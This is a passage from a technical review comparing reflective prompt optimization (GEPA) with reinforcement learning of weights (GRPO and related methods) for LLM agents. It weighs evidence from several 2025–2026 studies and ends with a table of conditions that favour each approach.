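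The claim of "up to 35 times" fewer attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. But the full search took 3,593, and a developer can't know which prompt will be best until it ends. GRPO also finished below the starting score on IFBench, so the claim compares GEPA with a training run that had learned nothing useful. Over whole searches, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer attempts than GRPO. Most of GEPA's attempts only measured validation scores, so a smaller validation set could reduce the number further.

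GEPA's reflection model received written feedback, such as which requirements an answer had failed, while GRPO received one number per attempt. GEPA's lead therefore comes from both reflection and better feedback.

GRPO's training may also have ended too early. On HotpotQA it gained only one point in 24,000 attempts, and Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands. GRPO trained only a small set of added weights, but training all the weights gave a similar result. The experiment is good evidence that GEPA learns faster on such tasks, but weaker evidence that it reaches a higher score in the end.

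All six tasks are also short. The programs make only a few model calls, so the results provide little evidence about finding one bad decision among 64 turns.

The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts it wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. A developer can't move trained weights between unrelated models in this way.

Much of GEPA's algorithm may be unnecessary when the reflection model is strong. In *Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026), a teacher model repeatedly revised a single prompt using feedback from attempts, without keeping a pool of candidates. This matched or beat GEPA with fewer attempts, and the advantage grew with stronger teachers. But GRPO did better on some interactive games that were less suited to prompt optimization. This exception matters here because games are closer to long agent tasks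 than single questions are.

### Training prompts and weights together

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) alternated the two methods. GEPA wrote a set of four or eight prompts, reinforcement learning updated the model's weights for six steps using all of them, and GEPA then revised the prompts for the changed model. Attempts at the same problem under different prompts were compared in one group, so training also compared the effects of the prompts. Agrawal is an author of this paper too, so it isn't an independent check on GEPA.

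Combining GEPA with reinforcement learning matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in 3 times fewer training steps on code output prediction and a hard version of HoVer, and in 1.4 times fewer on maths. These figures count weight updates, so they apparently leave out the attempts GEPA made between updates.

Tiwari and colleagues also fitted curves to estimate where each method would level off. The combination's estimated plateau was 47.4% against 43.0% on code, 49.2% against 46.4% on maths, and 25.0% against 17.3% on HoVer. These estimates extrapolate beyond the end of training, but the combination had also overtaken the best observed score on all three tasks.

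Tiwari and colleagues tested the trained weights and the final prompts separately to see where the improvement came from. On HoVer, the trained weights with the original prompt scored 11.6%, the final prompts with the original weights scored 10.6%, and the two together scored 21.2%. On maths, almost all of the rise from 20.0% to 47.2% came from the weights. They attribute this partly to the model used for maths, which was poor at following instructions, so a better prompt couldn't help it much.

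Changing the weights also made it harder for the model to learn a new task. After reinforcement learning on maths, the model's accuracy on HoVer fell to about zero within 40 steps of new training and stayed there. A model from the combined method learned HoVer almost as well as an untrained one. Its weights had changed less because the prompts held some of what it had learned. A developer can delete those prompts before the next task.

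*On-Policy Self-Distillation via Prompt Optimization* uses GEPA to find a useful prompt, then trains the model's weights so that it behaves the same way without the prompt. This worked better than GEPA alone.

### A coding agent with up to 50 turns

The closest comparison of the two approaches on long tasks is *Beyond Weight Updates*, by the independent researcher Chen (2026). Chen started with one coding agent and improved it in two ways. One used GEPA to rewrite everything around the model, including its instructions, tool descriptions and stored procedures. The other trained the model's weights with SAO, a reinforcement-learning method with a critic. Each attempt could last 50 turns and received one score at the end.

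| Version | SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | OfficeBench (150 tasks) | Terminal-Bench (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| GEPA only | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Trained weights only | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Trained weights scored higher on software repair and terminal commands, and GEPA scored higher on office tasks. Chen suggests that office work benefits more from better descriptions of the tools, while shell commands require fluency that only training gives. That explanation is plausible, but the gap is about three tasks on OfficeBench and eight on SWE-bench. Each version was run only once, so either result could be due to chance. The benefit of using trained weights and GEPA together is more convincing because it appears on all three benchmarks.

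Chen reports that training the weights took about 800 GPU-hours, while GEPA took about four hours and no GPU time. The 800 GPU-hours seem too few for the training described. If each of the roughly 1,000 steps used 128 new attempts at these long tasks, each attempt would have had only about 22 seconds of GPU time. Chen also doesn't describe using separate tasks to choose GEPA's best version and to test it, so GEPA's scores may be somewhat inflated.

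### Why the winner changes

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) suggests three variables that could explain such mixed results: what behaviour a method can produce, how efficiently it finds that behaviour, and how much information the feedback contains. Wahi offers these as hypotheses, and existing comparisons usually change more than one variable at once.

A prompt works best when someone could write down what the agent is doing wrong, as in GEPA's HotpotQA rule about searching for missing information. Skill at competition maths is much harder to write down. GRPO's lead on AIME fits this explanation, but 30 problems are too few to confirm it.

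In *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), GEPA's prompt search seemed to raise a question-asking model's score by 87%, but on 24 new tasks the gain was only 0.027 and could easily have been chance. The winning prompt was longer than the original, and the original did just as well when padded to the same length with meaningless text. The researchers concluded that any further improvement would have to come from training the model to ask better questions.

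Reinforcement learning has limits too. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) analyses the best policy GRPO can reach under a penalty for moving away from the original model. With pass-or-fail rewards, training multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, e^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If that factor is 100, a success rate of 1% becomes about 50%, but a rate of one in a million becomes only one in 10,000, and a rate of zero stays at zero.

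Wahi points out that a language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so success is rarely impossible. In practice, it matters whether a success turns up within the available attempts. The formula doesn't limit training without the penalty, but that training still needs some successes to learn from.

Reflection can supply the early successes that reinforcement learning needs. Tiwari and colleagues tested a puzzle in which the model had to find a path between two points in a network and almost never succeeded at first. With reinforcement learning alone, the reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps. When they added GEPA, which revises prompts through reflection and received feedback on where each proposed path went wrong, the reward began to rise at about step 50. GEPA's early prompts solved only a few problems, but that was enough for the model to start learning.

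*P^2O* (2026) uses GEPA for the same purpose on hard training problems. Its training reward stayed above GRPO's, and the number of unsolved problems fell steadily. The method had to exclude tokens whose probability the added prompt had changed drastically, because training otherwise collapsed near the end.

In an experiment by Lumer and colleagues, GEPA's gain disappeared without detailed feedback, which suggests that much of its advantage over GRPO comes from that feedback. A fairer comparison would give GEPA only the score, or turn the same written feedback into step-by-step rewards for GRPO.

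Whether the model's prior knowledge fits the task also matters. Prior knowledge helps little with the precise queries that WebShop's search engine requires. Reflexion barely improved GPT-3's results there, while training the weights of much smaller models led to far higher success rates. The models and test conditions differed, so this is only indirect evidence.

The other is noise. *p1* (2026) finds that the success of prompt optimization depends on how the reward varies. For example, suppose the true pass rates of candidate prompts have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the agent passes about half its tasks. One pass-or-fail result has a standard deviation of 50 points, so each prompt needs about (50 / 3)² ≈ 280 attempts before the noise in its average is as small as the differences between prompts. GRPO also needs more attempts when outcomes are noisy, but it doesn't have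 to pick a single best candidate from a few scores.

### Which method suits which conditions

Apparently no one has compared reflection with TD learning on long tasks scored only at the end. Chen's experiment comes closest, but its critic learns directly from final scores (λ = 1) instead of using TD learning. The BabyAI experiment included PPO with a critic, but its attempts lasted at most 32 actions. In the table, "inference" marks evidence that doesn't directly compare the methods under the stated condition.

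| Condition | Method favoured | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A short written rule would fix most failures | Prompt rewriting | GEPA beat GRPO by 19 points on HotpotQA, with richer feedback (Agrawal and colleagues) |
| The task needs a skill that is hard to describe | Weight training | Nearly all the maths gain came from the weights, in a model poor at following instructions (Tiwari and colleagues) |
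| The agent almost never succeeds | Reflection first, then weight training | Reward rose at about step 50 instead of 250 (Tiwari and colleagues) |
| The scoring explains what went wrong | Reflection | Inference: GEPA's gain vanished without detailed feedback, but the test didn't include GRPO |
| Prior knowledge fits the task, and attempts are expensive | Reflection, including as a training signal | RICOL needed about a tenth of PPO's actions in small grid worlds (*Retrospective In-Context Learning*) |
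| The environment follows arbitrary or hidden rules | Weight training | Inference: separate WebShop experiments with different models |
| Outcomes are very noisy | Averaging over many attempts | Inference: the calculation above, and Nakayashiki's finding that lessons can overreact to one failure |
| Attempts are plentiful, and the final score matters most | Both together | Higher estimated ceilings on three tasks (Tiwari and colleagues) |
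| Attempts are long and scored only at the end | Perhaps both together | Best on three benchmarks, with one run each (Chen); no comparison with TD learning |
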